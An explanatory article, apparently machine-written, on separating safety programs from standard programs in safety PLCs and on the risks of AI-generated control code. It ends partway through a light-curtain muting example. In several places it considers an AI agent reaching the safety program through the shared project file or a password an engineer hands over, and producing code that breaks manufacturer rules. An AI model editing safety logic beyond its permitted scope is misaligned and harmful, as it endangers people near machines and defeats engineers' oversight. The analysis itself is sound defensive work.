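# Separation of safety programs from standard programs in safety PLCs, and AI-generated control code

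## Safety PLCs, standard programs and code generators

A safety PLC (programmable logic controller) is an industrial computer that runs both a safety program, which protects people from a machine, and a standard program, which makes the machine do its work. Factories use ordinary PLCs to run conveyors, presses and packaging lines. A safety PLC is also certified for tasks such as stopping a robot when somebody opens the gate in the fence around it. Engineers often write both programs in the same engineering tool, such as Siemens' TIA Portal, and load them into the same controller. Language models now write PLC code too, and the harm that badly written code can do depends largely on which of the two programs it is in.

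### The scan cycle and the programming languages

A PLC repeats one short routine while it is switched on. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014) describes this routine for the company's S7-1500 controllers. The processor first copies the states of the inputs, such as door switches, push buttons and sensors, into a table in memory called the process image. It then runs the user's program on the copied values. At the end, it writes the results from a second table to the outputs, which switch motors, valves and lamps.

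In one example in the manual, a cycle takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds, depending on which branches the program takes and whether more urgent tasks interrupt it. If a cycle exceeds a limit, 150 milliseconds by default, the controller calls an error routine, or stops if the programmer has not supplied one. Whether a person or an AI writes the code, an input that changes just after the reading step has to wait for the next cycle, and a loop that runs too long delays everything after it. At these cycle times, an incorrect line runs about a hundred times a second.

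The languages come from an international standard, IEC 61131-3, named after the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the current edition IEC (2025) defines one textual language, Structured Text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. The edition that IEC (2013) published had a second textual language, Instruction List, which has since gone. Structured Text, which Siemens calls SCL, looks like ordinary computer code. A line that keeps a motor running after someone has let go of the start button reads:

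`Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;`

In ladder diagram, the same rule looks like an electrical circuit. The start contact and a contact for the motor are connected in parallel, a stop contact follows them, and a coil at the end of the line represents the motor. An electrician who has never written a program can usually follow it. Function block diagram shows the rule as an OR box wired to an AND box. The standard adds sequential function chart, which organizes a program into steps, such as clamp, drill and release, with a condition that must hold before the next step begins.

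Programmers have fewer languages to choose from for safety programs than for standard programs. In Siemens controllers, they can use only ladder or function block diagram, with a reduced set of operations and data types, according to Siemens' training document *PROFIsafe and PROFINET with ET 200SP and SIMATIC S7-1500* (2021).

### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

A safety function is an action that keeps or brings a machine into a safe state. Each one addresses a particular hazard and must reduce its risk to an acceptable level, according to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute. Typical examples are removing torque from a motor when a guard door opens and holding a drive below a set speed while a technician adjusts the machine. Every safety function runs through a chain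 in which a sensor detects a condition, logic evaluates the signal, and an actuator switches.

Where the chain begins and ends matters more than one might expect, because the failure rates of its links add up. Hauke and colleagues describe a door that stops five drives, of which only two can hurt a person standing at that door. The designer should count only those two:

failure rate of the function = door switch + logic + drive 1 + drive 3

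This rate is the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and it is graded on two scales. The performance level (PL), the scale machine builders use most, runs from a to e. The safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4 and is also used in other industries, though level 4 does not occur in machinery.

| PL | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
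| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in more than a thousand years of continuous running. IEC (2022), an introduction to the general safety standard IEC 61508, expresses the same idea as a reduction in risk. A SIL 1 function makes an accident 10 to 100 times less frequent, and a SIL 3 function makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times less frequent. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

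Designers pick the required PL by asking whether the likely injury is reversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they can get out of the way. The worst answer to all three leads to PL e, and the mildest to PL a. The level applies to the whole safety function, so even though Siemens rates its safety controllers for use up to SIL 3 and PL e, a poor door switch or a programming mistake can still leave the function far below that.

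### Random failures and systematic faults

The failure rates in the table describe random hardware failures, which happen as hardware wears out. For example, a relay contact welds shut or a transistor fails. Nobody can predict when such a failure will happen, but engineers can estimate how often. The remedies are good components, self-tests and a second channel that takes over when the first one fails.

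A systematic fault is an error in the specification, the design or the code. Suppose a programmer forgets that opening the door must also stop the robot in setup mode. Every controller running that program will fail to stop the robot when the door opens in that mode, and replacing parts will not fix the fault. A second channel running the same program will fail in the same way. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, including any errors a language model makes in control code.

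Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines for ordinary software, two or three for well-written software, and fewer than one per 10,000 lines for the Space Shuttle. These are rough figures for software in general and may not hold for PLC programs. The causes of actual incidents are more informative. IEC reports a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in plants and on machines, which traced 44 percent to the specification, 15 percent to design and implementation, and 20 percent to changes made after the system had gone into service. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small (44 percent is 15 incidents), but the largest group of failures began before anyone wrote code, with a wrong or missing statement of what the system should do. A code generator that correctly implements a faulty specification will reproduce its errors.

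No one can reliably estimate a failure rate for mistakes in reasoning, so the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 regulates how people work. It calls for a written specification reviewed by a second person, readable code, tests of the parts and the whole, and a final check against the specification. These requirements increase with the performance level (PL). Hauke and colleagues interpret them to mean that at PL c programmers may write the specification themselves and have colleagues review it, while at PL e the project manager may need to write it and the reviewer must be more independent.

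The certificate on a safety PLC does not cover the logic of the safety program, which remains the programmer's responsibility. "Fail-safe" means that the controller processes the program correctly, as Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018) explains.

### From relays to one controller

For decades engineers kept computers out of safety functions and wired emergency stops and door switches to relays. The "hard-and-fast rule", as a columnist put it in Control Design's *Machine Safety Update*, was that anything even remotely connected with safety had to be hard-wired. Relays are simple and predictable, but adding a function means new wiring, and they give little help in finding faults. *A holistic approach to Automation Safety*, a paper by Eitzman of the PLC maker Rockwell Automation, describes several emergency stops wired in a row to one relay. When the circuit opens, the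 machine stops, and the maintenance crew has to find out whether somebody pressed a button or a wire broke. A safety PLC can report which device tripped, and an engineer can change its logic without rewiring the cabinet.

Safety PLCs were originally separate from standard PLCs. According to Hebert's *Integrating Safety and Control* (2011), machine builders had until recently needed two automation systems, and the second often had its own safety PLC and wired I/O network. A supplier's representative in Control Design's *The popularity of integrated control and safety continues to improve* dates the merger of the two systems to the mid-2000s, when revised standards allowed integrated safety devices.

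Cost was a major reason for combining safety and standard control in one PLC. One controller costs less than two, staff learn one tool, and fault messages from both sides appear on the same screen. Most of the people who make this case sell the controllers, but the accident insurers' handbook gives the same motive. Hauke and colleagues call separate PLCs with separate programming systems the most far-reaching form of separation, but concede that a single programming system is desirable "for economic reasons in particular".

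Many manufacturers still let only a few dedicated people learn the safety hardware and software, on the theory that staff who do not know a system are less likely to compromise it. Eitzman, whose company sells integrated systems, calls this "a sound approach, but one that generally adds costs". It also relies partly on unfamiliarity, which is weak protection against a language model trained on the manuals. When safety functions were wired through relays, a model writing code for the standard PLC could not have changed the wiring. In a combined controller, restrictions in the controller and the engineering tool have to provide the separation that the wiring used to provide.

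### A robot cell

In an example robot cell, a robot stacks boxes on pallets inside a fence. People enter through a guard door for maintenance. A conveyor carries pallets through an opening in the fence, and a light curtain, a row of light beams, covers that opening. A reset button and an emergency stop are outside the fence. ABB's manual for its AC500-S safety PLC uses a similar production cell as a worked example. In both cells, the ordinary application controls the process and the safety circuit enables it.

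| Part of the cell | Safety program | Standard program |
|---|---|---|
| Guard door | Stops the robot when the door opens | Brings the robot to a convenient pause when someone asks to enter |
| Light curtain | Stops the robot when a person breaks the beams; lets pallets through | Runs the conveyor and spaces the pallets |
| Reset button | Restores permission to move after a stop | Lights a lamp to show that a reset is due |
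| Emergency stop | Removes power from the robot and the conveyor | Records the stop and displays its cause |
| Robot | Grants or withdraws permission to move | Chooses the job and starts each movement |

Suppose someone opens the door while the robot is working. The safety program reads the door switch and withdraws permission to move, which removes torque from the motors. The standard program may still be commanding the next movement, but the robot does not move. Once the person has left and closed the door, someone presses reset from a place where they can see that the cell is empty. The reset only restores permission, and the robot stays still until the standard program sends a separate start command.

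The light curtain is harder, because it has to stop the cell for a person but not for a pallet. The usual solution is muting, in which the safety program briefly ignores the curtain while sensors confirm that a pallet is passing. In ABB's example, four muting sensors must respond in sequence, and an invalid sequence is treated as an error that stops the cell. If the muting logic is too permissive, a person could pass through the curtain without stopping the cell.

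A blow from the robot could kill, and a person inside could hardly avoid it. Based on the three questions, the door function therefore needs PL d if people go in less often than once every 15 minutes and spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time there. If an operator has to go in every ten minutes to clear a jam, it needs PL e.

The standard program can affect the required performance level. The designer may lower that level by one step when a hazardous event is improbable, and Hauke and colleagues include the reliability of the ordinary control system among the possible reasons for judging it improbable. They also mention that software errors can make hazardous events more likely. A designer might therefore lower the requirement to PL c because the standard program is well proven. If a generator later rewrites that program, this justification no longer holds, even though the safety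 program has not changed.

### The generator and two questions

A generator here is a language model that writes or edits control programs. In the simplest case, an engineer describes a task, receives Structured Text and pastes it into the engineering tool. A generator can also work as an agent with tools to open the project, change a block, compile, read the error messages and try again, and it may be able to load the result into the controller. If an engineer asks it to hold back the next pallet until the robot has finished, everything it needs is in the standard program. If the request is to end nuisance stops at the conveyor opening, the quickest solution may be a longer muting time, which belongs to the safety program. This raises the questions of whether the controller and the engineering tool can restrict a generator to the standard program, and what happens to the people who rely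 on the door and the light curtain if they cannot, or if an engineer deliberately gives it the safety program.

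## How one controller runs a safety program beside a standard program

A safety PLC can run conveyor code and door-monitoring code side by side because it is designed so that a failure in the conveyor code cannot disturb the data or timing of the door-monitoring code. Engineers call this property non-interference. It lets a programmer or an AI code generator rewrite the conveyor code without anyone having to prove again that opening the guard door stops the robot. Manufacturers achieve non-interference in different ways, and some of the differences matter more for worn-out hardware than for badly written code.

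### Non-interference in memory and in time

Suppose the conveyor code in the robot cell keeps a list of 20 pallets, and a bug makes it write to position 21. This overwrites whatever variable comes next in memory. If that variable records whether the guard door is open, the robot may keep moving with a person inside the cell. Or suppose the same code searches the list in a loop that never ends. The door variable is intact in this case, but the processor never leaves the loop to check it.

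WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Checkpoints and Temporal Separation* (2017), a paper from a maker of operating systems for safety devices, gives a name to the protection against each mistake. Under spatial separation, the other code cannot access any memory or peripheral that the safety code needs. Under temporal separation, the safety code always gets enough running time, however busy or faulty the other code is. The timing condition fits in one line:

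C + I ≤ D

The timing condition is C + I ≤ D, where C is the longest time the safety program needs for one run, I is the longest time everything else on the computer can delay it, and D is its deadline. If the safety program needs 4 milliseconds and must finish within 10, other software may delay it by at most 6 milliseconds. The memory condition is that the standard program cannot change the safety program's variables, except for values the engineer has set aside for exchange between the two.

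If the safety logic reads a standard signal, a wrong value can enter without breaking any memory or timing rule. WITTENSTEIN's paper therefore also requires that data arriving through unrated software or wiring be checked before safety code uses it.

Non-interference also protects only the safety program. The safety program is supposed to disturb the standard program, such as when it withdraws the robot's permission to move.

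### The rule in IEC 61508-3

When safety software shares a computer with other software, IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, counts all of it as safety-related unless the designers can show that failures in the other software cannot harm the safety functions. Similarly, two safety functions with different SILs both take the higher level unless they are independent of each other. Without the exception for non-interfering software, the routine that lights the reset lamp in a SIL 3 controller would need a specification, reviews and tests to SIL 3. Few machine builders would accept that, so the combined controller's commercial viability depends on evidence that the standard program cannot interfere with the safety program.

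The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, includes the rule as a check at every SIL in its guide for assessors. The assessor looks for a clear distinction between safety and other functions, a justification for how the designers divided the software, and evidence that the parts do not interfere with each other.

An annex to the standard, IEC (2010), covers techniques for achieving this on a single computer. The annex is informative, so designers may choose other techniques. The usual technique for memory is hardware that blocks a program from addresses outside its own area. QNX, another maker of operating systems, calls this protection fundamental to all other forms of isolation but not sufficient alone. For timing, designers can give each program a fixed slot, rank programs by priority, or cut off a program that overruns.

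A timer can also raise an alarm when safety code runs late. According to WITTENSTEIN's paper, such a timer detects a breach but does not enforce separation. Detection may be enough on a machine that is safe once it stops, because the alarm can stop the machine.

The 2010 edition is still current, though probably not for long. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project record for IEC (2026), which still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the annex on non-interference as guidance, with separate parts on memory, timing and programming languages. It also has a binding annex on confidence in the offline tools that engineers use to produce safety software.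 This annex might well apply to a language model that writes safety code.

Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a message to a system safety mailing list, noted that the safety standard requires an analysis of non-interference and asked how anyone establishes that it has been done well. For a safety PLC, the manufacturer does the analysis and a certification body such as TÜV Rheinland checks it. Neither knows what standard programs customers will write, so the evidence has to hold for any standard program that the engineering tool will compile, whether a person or a language model wrote it. If the analysis is sound, generated standard code poses no new kind of problem for the controller. The remaining risk is a firmware flaw that no customer's program has yet triggered, and a generator that writes a lot of unusual code is more likely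 than most programmers to trigger such a flaw.

### Siemens: two programs on one processor

In a Siemens F-CPU, the company's name for a controller with safety functions, the standard program and the safety program run on the same processor. The standard program repeats its scan cycle. At a fixed interval, a timer interrupts it and starts the safety program, which reads the fail-safe inputs, runs its logic and sets the fail-safe outputs. The standard program then continues from where it stopped. An endless loop in the standard code for a conveyor does not delay the safety logic for a door, because the timer still interrupts the loop.

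The programmer writes only part of the safety program. Siemens's training document explains that the compiler performs safety checks and adds blocks that detect faults and react to them. Users cannot manipulate the blocks that do this checking. The processor also regularly tests itself and its commands, and monitors whether the parts of the program run in the right order and at the right time. Input and output modules must regularly send sign-of-life signals. If any of these checks or signals fails, the system goes to a safe state.

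### Diverse processing

A single processor cannot check itself just by repeating a calculation, because a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer twice. Siemens therefore has the processor do the calculation a second time in a different form. Take a rule from the robot cell, where A means that the guard door is closed, B means that the light curtain is clear, and C is the robot's permission to move:

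`C = A AND B`

The compiler adds a second calculation, which uses the opposite values and the opposite operation:

`D = NOT A OR NOT B`

By De Morgan's law, D must always be the opposite of C. The controller compares them after the calculation and stops unless `D = NOT C`. It stores the inverted inputs separately in a different data format, so an error in one copy is unlikely to appear in the other.

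| Situation | A | NOT A | B | NOT B | C | D | NOT C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, curtain clear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Match: robot may move |
| Door open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Match: robot stays still |
| Door open, memory error turns A into 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Mismatch: controller stops |
| Second door open, program ignores it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Match: robot may move |

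In the third row, a single bit has changed in memory, so A wrongly indicates that the door is closed. The first calculation therefore permits movement. The second still uses the correct inverted value, so D is 1 where it should be 0, and the controller stops. The separate copies matter because if the controller computed `NOT A` from the damaged A, both calculations would agree on the wrong answer. They also help protect against the standard program, since a stray write that changes A but not its inverted copy causes the same mismatch.

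The comparison misses some bit errors because they don't change the result at that moment. If the door is open and somebody is also standing in the light curtain, an error that changes A to 1 leaves C at 0, and the robot stays still. The regular self-tests partly serve to find such faults before a second one occurs.

The fourth row shows a systematic fault. The cell has gained a second guard door, but whoever updated the specification forgot to require both doors to be closed, so the program still contains `A AND B`. Someone opens the second door and walks in. Both calculations are correct and their results match, so the robot is still allowed to move.

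No refinement of the method would catch this. For any logic f that the programmer writes, the compiler builds a counterpart g such that

g(NOT A, NOT B) = NOT f(A, B)

This equation holds for every f, including the wrong ones. If a generator writes `A OR B` where the cell needs `A AND B`, the compiler adds `NOT A AND NOT B`, and the comparison succeeds even with the door open. Diverse processing checks only that the processor has carried out the program correctly, so it cannot detect a program that differs from what was intended.

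### Rockwell: a safety task and a second processor

Rockwell's GuardLogix controllers make the division more visible to the programmer. According to Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5570 and Compact GuardLogix 5370 Reference Manual* (2024), every project contains exactly one safety task, which engineers cannot delete. This task holds safety programs, which consist of safety routines that work on safety tags ("tag" is Rockwell's word for a variable). A safety program cannot contain standard routines or standard tags. Standard code may read safety tags that belong to the whole controller, but only safety logic or another safety controller may write them. Code outside a safety program cannot access the tags that belong to that program.

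The safety task starts at a fixed interval of up to 500 milliseconds and does the same things each time:

1. The controller reads the safety inputs, and any standard values that the engineer has mapped into the safety program, and freezes them.
2. It executes the safety logic on the frozen values.
3. It updates the safety outputs.

Freezing the values prevents the standard program from changing a number halfway through a calculation. It also stops timers from advancing during a run. A routine that looped until a timer expired would therefore never finish, and the controller would shut off the safety outputs because the run had taken too long.

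For SIL 3, two processors run the safety task. The primary controller also runs the standard tasks, while the second processor, the safety partner, runs only the safety task. If their results differ or they lose communication, the controller faults instead of continuing on one processor. The partner is optional in the newer 5580 series. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix System* page lists the controller at SIL 2 and PL d without the partner, and at SIL 3 and PL e with it.

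The second processor protects well against a failing chip but not against a systematic fault, because it runs the same program as the first. The engineer loads the program once, into the primary controller, which then configures the second processor.

According to Rockwell's manual, communication commands can delay the safety task during development. Until engineers lock the safety program or generate a signature for it, these commands can write to safety memory, and the task has to wait for them to finish. Rockwell warns that online edits could make a task with a 1-millisecond interval miss its time limit, and advises adding 2 milliseconds to the limit. The delay is a small breach of temporal separation, and its effect is an unwanted stop.

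On the GuardLogix 5570, engineers may put SIL 1 and SIL 2 safety functions in the standard tasks if they follow the requirements of a separate manual. The manufacturer permits this because of the quality of the controller's built-in diagnostics. The smaller Compact GuardLogix 5370 does not support it. On some machines, therefore, code outside the safety task also protects people. Before letting an AI generator write code everywhere except the safety task, a plant would have to find out whether its engineers had used this option, which the task names do not show.

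### Phoenix Contact and Beckhoff: separate safety hardware

Phoenix Contact, a German manufacturer, runs the safety program on a separate Safety PLC in its PLCnext range, either built into the same housing as the standard controller or plugged onto it as a module. According to *Safety-Related Area*, a help page for the company's engineering tool, PLCnext Engineer, the Safety PLC allows exactly one task, which runs exactly one program, S_Main. Engineers can change only a few of the task's properties. A project may contain other safety programs, but they do not run.

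The two controllers share data through exchange variables. An engineer creates one in each controller and links them, and the link appears in the Safety PLC's list of data. An indexing mistake in the standard program cannot overwrite the door variable, because that variable is in another computer. Conveyor code cannot use up the Safety PLC's running time either.

Beckhoff, another German manufacturer, separates the two programs further in TwinSAFE by running them on different hardware. An industrial PC runs the standard program, and a small safety logic module among the input and output terminals runs the safety program. The PC's only safety role is to carry messages between the safety logic and the safety inputs and outputs. Each message has a checksum, an address and a sequence check, and must arrive within a time limit. If faulty standard code freezes the PC, the messages stop arriving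 and the safety outputs switch off.

Rockwell's safety network works on the same principle. The sending and receiving devices detect any errors that the bridges and switches between them introduce, so the bridges and switches do not need their own SIL 3 certificates.

WITTENSTEIN's paper describes separate processors as the ideal case for proving temporal separation, because no argument about scheduling is needed. It describes separate cores on one chip as equivalent, which seems too generous because its own diagram of the multi-core design shows shared peripherals. One core can delay another by keeping a shared device busy.

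### Restricted languages and ready-made blocks

All these manufacturers also limit what programmers can write in a safety program. Siemens permits two graphical languages, while Rockwell allows only ladder logic in the safety task, and only safety-certified instructions. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 Controller Features* lists the standard-task features that the safety task lacks, including Structured Text, function block diagrams, sequential function charts and the online import of program components.

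Standards call such languages limited variability languages. The programmer combines ready-made functions but, unlike a C programmer, cannot build arbitrary ones. Because a program cannot freely access memory addresses, it has little opportunity to write outside its own variables. These languages also have fewer ways to branch and repeat, so the manufacturer can estimate run time more reliably and a reviewer can follow the logic on a printed page.

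Much of the safety logic comes as certified function blocks. Rockwell's manual lists data types for emergency stops, light curtains, safety mats, two-hand controls and muting with two or four sensors, each matching a ready-made instruction. A programmer who needs muting for the pallet opening only has to connect the block and set its times, without working out the sensor sequence.

The certificate covers only the inside of the block. The programmer is still responsible for connections and settings, and mistakes in them can be hard to see. For example, some Rockwell instructions compare the two channels of a door switch and report a fault if they disagree. The input module can make the same comparison. Either comparison works alone, but if the programmer turns on both, the module hides the disagreement from the instruction, which then never reports it. An AI code generator that has learned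 each block from its description could easily make this mistake.

The language restrictions make it only modestly harder to put generated code into the safety program. A GuardLogix safety task does not accept Structured Text, the form in which a language model most naturally writes PLC code. But Rockwell's engineering tool can import and export program logic as files, and a model that can write files can write ladder logic. A project will not verify if it has imported tags that do not belong in a safety program, but Rockwell also tells users to check themselves that their safety logic does not try to read or write standard tags. The restrictions also do not exclude logic such as `A OR B`, which is legal in every one of these languages.

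### Time limits and the safe state

When one of the checks fails, the controller must respond safely without knowing what went wrong. For nearly all machines this means switching off. Rockwell's safety modules treat "off" as the safe state for both their outputs and the input data they send to the controller, so the safety program responds to a broken cable as it would to an open door. The certification assumes that a machine without power is safe, so a lifting magnet that drops its load when the current fails needs a different design.

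The time limit on the safety program, usually called a watchdog, triggers the same response. In a GuardLogix controller the engineer sets both the interval of the safety task and its watchdog, which may not be longer than the interval. The slowest possible reaction of the logic is then:

reaction time of the logic ≤ interval + watchdog

With an interval of 20 milliseconds and a watchdog of 10, the controller takes at most 30 milliseconds to pass on the signal that a door has opened. A robot arm moving at 2 meters per second travels 6 centimeters in that time. The door switch, input module, output module and motor add their own delays, and designers use the total delay to decide how far the fence must be from the robot.

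Engineers can also choose the priority of the safety task. It is usually the highest in the controller, but if a standard task has higher priority, a long calculation in that task can delay the safety task until the watchdog trips. AI-generated standard code could therefore shut down the cell, perhaps many times a day. It could not make the door function respond more slowly than the limit, because the controller would switch the outputs off first. The designers intended bad standard code to interrupt production without weakening the protection.

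### What the designs share

The 61508 Association has a ranking for process plants, where engineers face the same choice on a larger scale. An introduction to combined systems from The 61508 Association (2023) distinguishes four grades: air-gapped, interfaced, integrated and common. Air-gapped systems have separate engineering software, workstations, networks, controllers and input and output modules, often from different suppliers. Interfaced systems add a simple data link between the two controllers. Integrated and common systems share progressively more. Sorted in the same way, with the least shared at the top, the machine controllers look like this:

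| Design | Processor | Memory | Engineering tool | Project file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two PLCs from different suppliers | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Beckhoff TwinSAFE | Separate | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Phoenix Contact PLCnext | Separate | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Rockwell GuardLogix with safety partner | One shared, one for safety only | Partly shared | Shared | Shared |
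| Siemens F-CPU | Shared | Shared, with protected safety data | Shared | Shared |

The designs differ in the processor and memory columns, which are the ones that matter for hardware faults, but Siemens and Rockwell both hold certificates up to SIL 3 and PL e. A shared processor with enough checking can satisfy the assessors as well as two processors can, so the order of the table is a poor guide to hardware reliability.

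Any of these designs should protect the safety program's memory and timing from wrong code in the standard program. A buyer worried about generated conveyor code therefore has little reason to prefer TwinSAFE to an F-CPU for this protection. The protection is easier to justify in the designs with separate processors, though, because it depends on less firmware being correct.

The processor and memory columns are irrelevant to wrong code in the safety program, because every design executes the code as written, including those that execute it twice and compare the results. How wrong code could get there depends on the engineering tool and the project file, which the safety and standard programs share in all four integrated products. An agent with permission to open the project and edit the conveyor code has the safety program in the same file. Siemens' *SIMATIC Safety* (2022) also counts the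 safety settings of the controller and its modules as safety-related project data, so these need protection too. Passwords and signatures, rather than the processor design, protect the safety program and these settings.

Only the air-gapped arrangement in the top row of the table would give a generator working on standard code no access to the safety program through its own tool. The 61508 Association calls this arrangement a "legacy concept". Machine builders gave it up when the tool's users were engineers they had trained, but they can still restore part of the separation without changing supplier. Rockwell shows an arrangement in which a standard controller handles a drive's motion and a separate GuardLogix controller handles only the drive's safety connection. Each controller has its own project, so a plant could give the generator the standard project and keep the safety project on another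 workstation, though it would need a second controller.

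## Standard signals that the safety program reads

A wrong value can pass between the two programs even when they are in separate projects or on separate controllers. In the robot cell, the safety program must read which operating mode the operator has chosen and whether somebody has pressed reset, and it may also read whether the conveyor is running. The standard program needs the reason the robot stopped so that it can display it. Because the programs must exchange such data, engineers cannot separate them completely, according to Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023).

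A standard signal that the safety program reads from outside itself can endanger the people near the robot, unlike a value that the program sends out to light a lamp.

### Which way data may flow

In a Siemens controller, the standard program can read all the data of the safety program but cannot write to its protected data blocks. The controller does not check the integrity of values as they leave the safety program. Similarly, Rockwell Automation's *Controller Data Flow Capabilities* classifies a safety value as standard data once an external device, such as an operator panel, has read it. A door signal that passes from the safety program to the standard program and back should therefore count as a standard signal, even if nothing has altered it.

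The makers differ more in how they let the safety program read standard signals. A Siemens safety program can directly read a variable in a standard data block, a flag in general memory or an ordinary input. Rockwell allows only one route, called tag mapping. The engineer pairs a standard tag with a safety tag in a dialog box, and the controller copies the value across at the start of each run of the safety program. Rockwell Automation's *Map standard tags to safety tags* explains that the safety logic does not read the standard tag directly because the controller cannot guarantee that the tag's data is safe.

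The copy is called a safety tag but isn't a safety-rated signal, and a reviewer or code generator that reads the ladder logic without the mapping table could easily mistake it for one. Phoenix Contact's exchange variables avoid this problem because they are always standard variables, even inside the Safety PLC, according to the company's *Exchanging Data between Controller and Safety PLC*. Siemens' engineering tool prints a list of the standard variables that the safety program evaluates, but the list leaves out any that a password-protected block reads.

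Direct reading can also disrupt Siemens' diverse processing. If an operator panel or an urgent standard routine changes a variable between the two calculations, the results differ and the controller stops. Siemens' *Programmierleitfaden Safety für SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2024), a newer German edition of the guideline, uses three data blocks to prevent this. The standard program writes to one block, a short routine copies it into a second just before each safety run, and the third carries data in the opposite direction. Generated code that omits these blocks may stop production, but it will not weaken the protection.

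### The structure of a shared block and the values in it

A data block is a named list of variables, such as `Conveyor_Running` (true or false) and `Mode` (a whole number). Their names and types make up the block's structure, and the standard program writes the variables' values while the machine runs.

Siemens' *Safety Programming Guideline* (2017) warned that the safety program's access protection did not cover standard data blocks shared by the safety and standard programs. Anyone working on the standard program could change such a block, and the safety program then had to be recompiled. Siemens advised agreeing on an interface that the standard programmer would never have to change.

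Siemens has since closed this gap by making TIA Portal, from version 16, ask for the safety password when somebody changes a standard block that the safety program uses. The 2023 guideline also recommends building shared blocks from a special data type that only people with the password can change. After a change, an engineer still has to recompile the safety program and stop the controller to load the result. Under the safety manual, which Siemens treats as decisive where its documents differ, only people with access to the safety data may make structural changes. Recompiling after such a change leaves the safety signature the same as before.

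A generator that tries to add a pallet counter to the shared block should therefore trigger a password prompt. An engineer in a hurry might enter the password to let the job finish, which would give the generator access to far more than a counter. It is safer to keep the shared block small and give the generator a separate block for everything else.

These restrictions do not apply to the values. Suppose the standard program contains this line:

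`Conveyor_Running := Motor_Feedback;`

Anyone who can edit the standard program can replace `Motor_Feedback` with something else without the safety password and without recompiling the safety program.

Rockwell's controllers have the same limitation. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Programming Considerations* states that engineers cannot create, change or delete a mapping once they have locked the safety program or generated a signature for it. But they can still force standard tags (override their values by hand) whether or not the project is locked, according to Rockwell's *Force Data*. The lock therefore fixes which tag the safety task copies, but not that tag's value.

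### The makers' rule

In principle, Siemens allows a safety program to process only fail-safe signals. If the program has to use a standard signal, the programmer must add checks that rule out any dangerous state. Rockwell Automation (2024) forbids engineers from using standard data to control a safety output directly, and its data-flow rules require suitably rated inputs for SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions.

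Both versions of the rule can be written as one condition. Let s stand for the safe signals, u for the standard signals and P(s) for the permission that the safe signals justify by themselves, with 1 for "may move" and 0 for "stop". Then:

Enable(s, u) ≤ P(s) for every value of u

`P AND u` meets this condition because a wrong `u` can only remove permission, but `P OR u` breaks it because a wrong `u` can grant permission that the safe signals do not support.

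An engineer described running into this rule in the forum thread *controllogix l62s reading standard tags in a safety task*. A gantry picked goods from a pallet, and people requested entry by pressing a button connected to a safety input. The safety program also had to check that the gantry was out of the way, but only standard tags held its position. The engineer hoped to avoid wiring an ordinary output to a safety input for this one signal. That wiring would not have helped, because the value would still have come from standard code. A switch that detects the gantry directly, connected to a safety input, would give the safety program a signal that does not depend on standard code.

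### Checks on a standard signal

Siemens suggests three ways for the safety program to check a standard signal. It can compare a number with upper and lower limits, use set and reset instructions so that the signal can switch a motor off but not on, or combine the signal with a fail-safe condition through an AND operation. The limit check is the weakest of the three. If a drive may run at up to 500 millimeters per second, a value of 400 passes even when the correct value is 100. Siemens also acknowledges that some variables have no sufficiently simple plausibility check.

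Rockwell's example adds edge detection, so the program reacts to a change in the signal instead of its level. The mapped tag must change from 0 to 1 to set a latch, and the output stays on only while a safety input is also on. If the standard signal sticks at 1, the output does not restart by itself when the safety input returns. For fault resets, Rockwell Automation's *Input and Output Line Conditioning* uses the falling edge, when the operator releases the button, so a reset signal that gets stuck on has no effect.

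Values typed into an operator panel need more care. Rockwell requires the panel to send a new value twice, in separate commands, to two different tags. The safety logic checks that the two values match and lie within the permitted range. The panel then reads both values back, and a trained operator compares and confirms them.

These checks work well against stuck contacts and garbled messages, but much less well against wrong code, which can keep producing clean edges and plausible numbers. For example, Siemens' block for acknowledging faults from a panel requires the value 6 for exactly one cycle and then, within a minute, a preset identification number for one cycle. A faulty panel is unlikely to send this sequence. Siemens forbids programmers to trigger both steps with a single key, but a few lines of standard code could do so. The safety signature would not reveal this, because it does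 not cover what feeds that input. An engineer who asks an AI code generator for a one-touch acknowledge button could therefore get code that the manual prohibits.

### A light curtain that relies on the conveyor

Suppose the designer of the robot cell reasons that pallets move only when the conveyor runs, and writes this safety logic to mute the light curtain:

`Muting = Conveyor_Running`

`Enable = EStop_OK AND (Curtain_Clear OR Muting)`

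`EStop_OK` and `Curtain_Clear` come from safe inputs, while `Conveyor_Running` is a standard signal.

| EStop_OK | Curtain_Clear | Conveyor_Running | Enable | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | Emergency stop: robot stays still |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Opening clear: robot works |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Opening clear: robot works |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Beams broken, belt stopped: robot stops |
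| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Beams broken, belt running: robot works |

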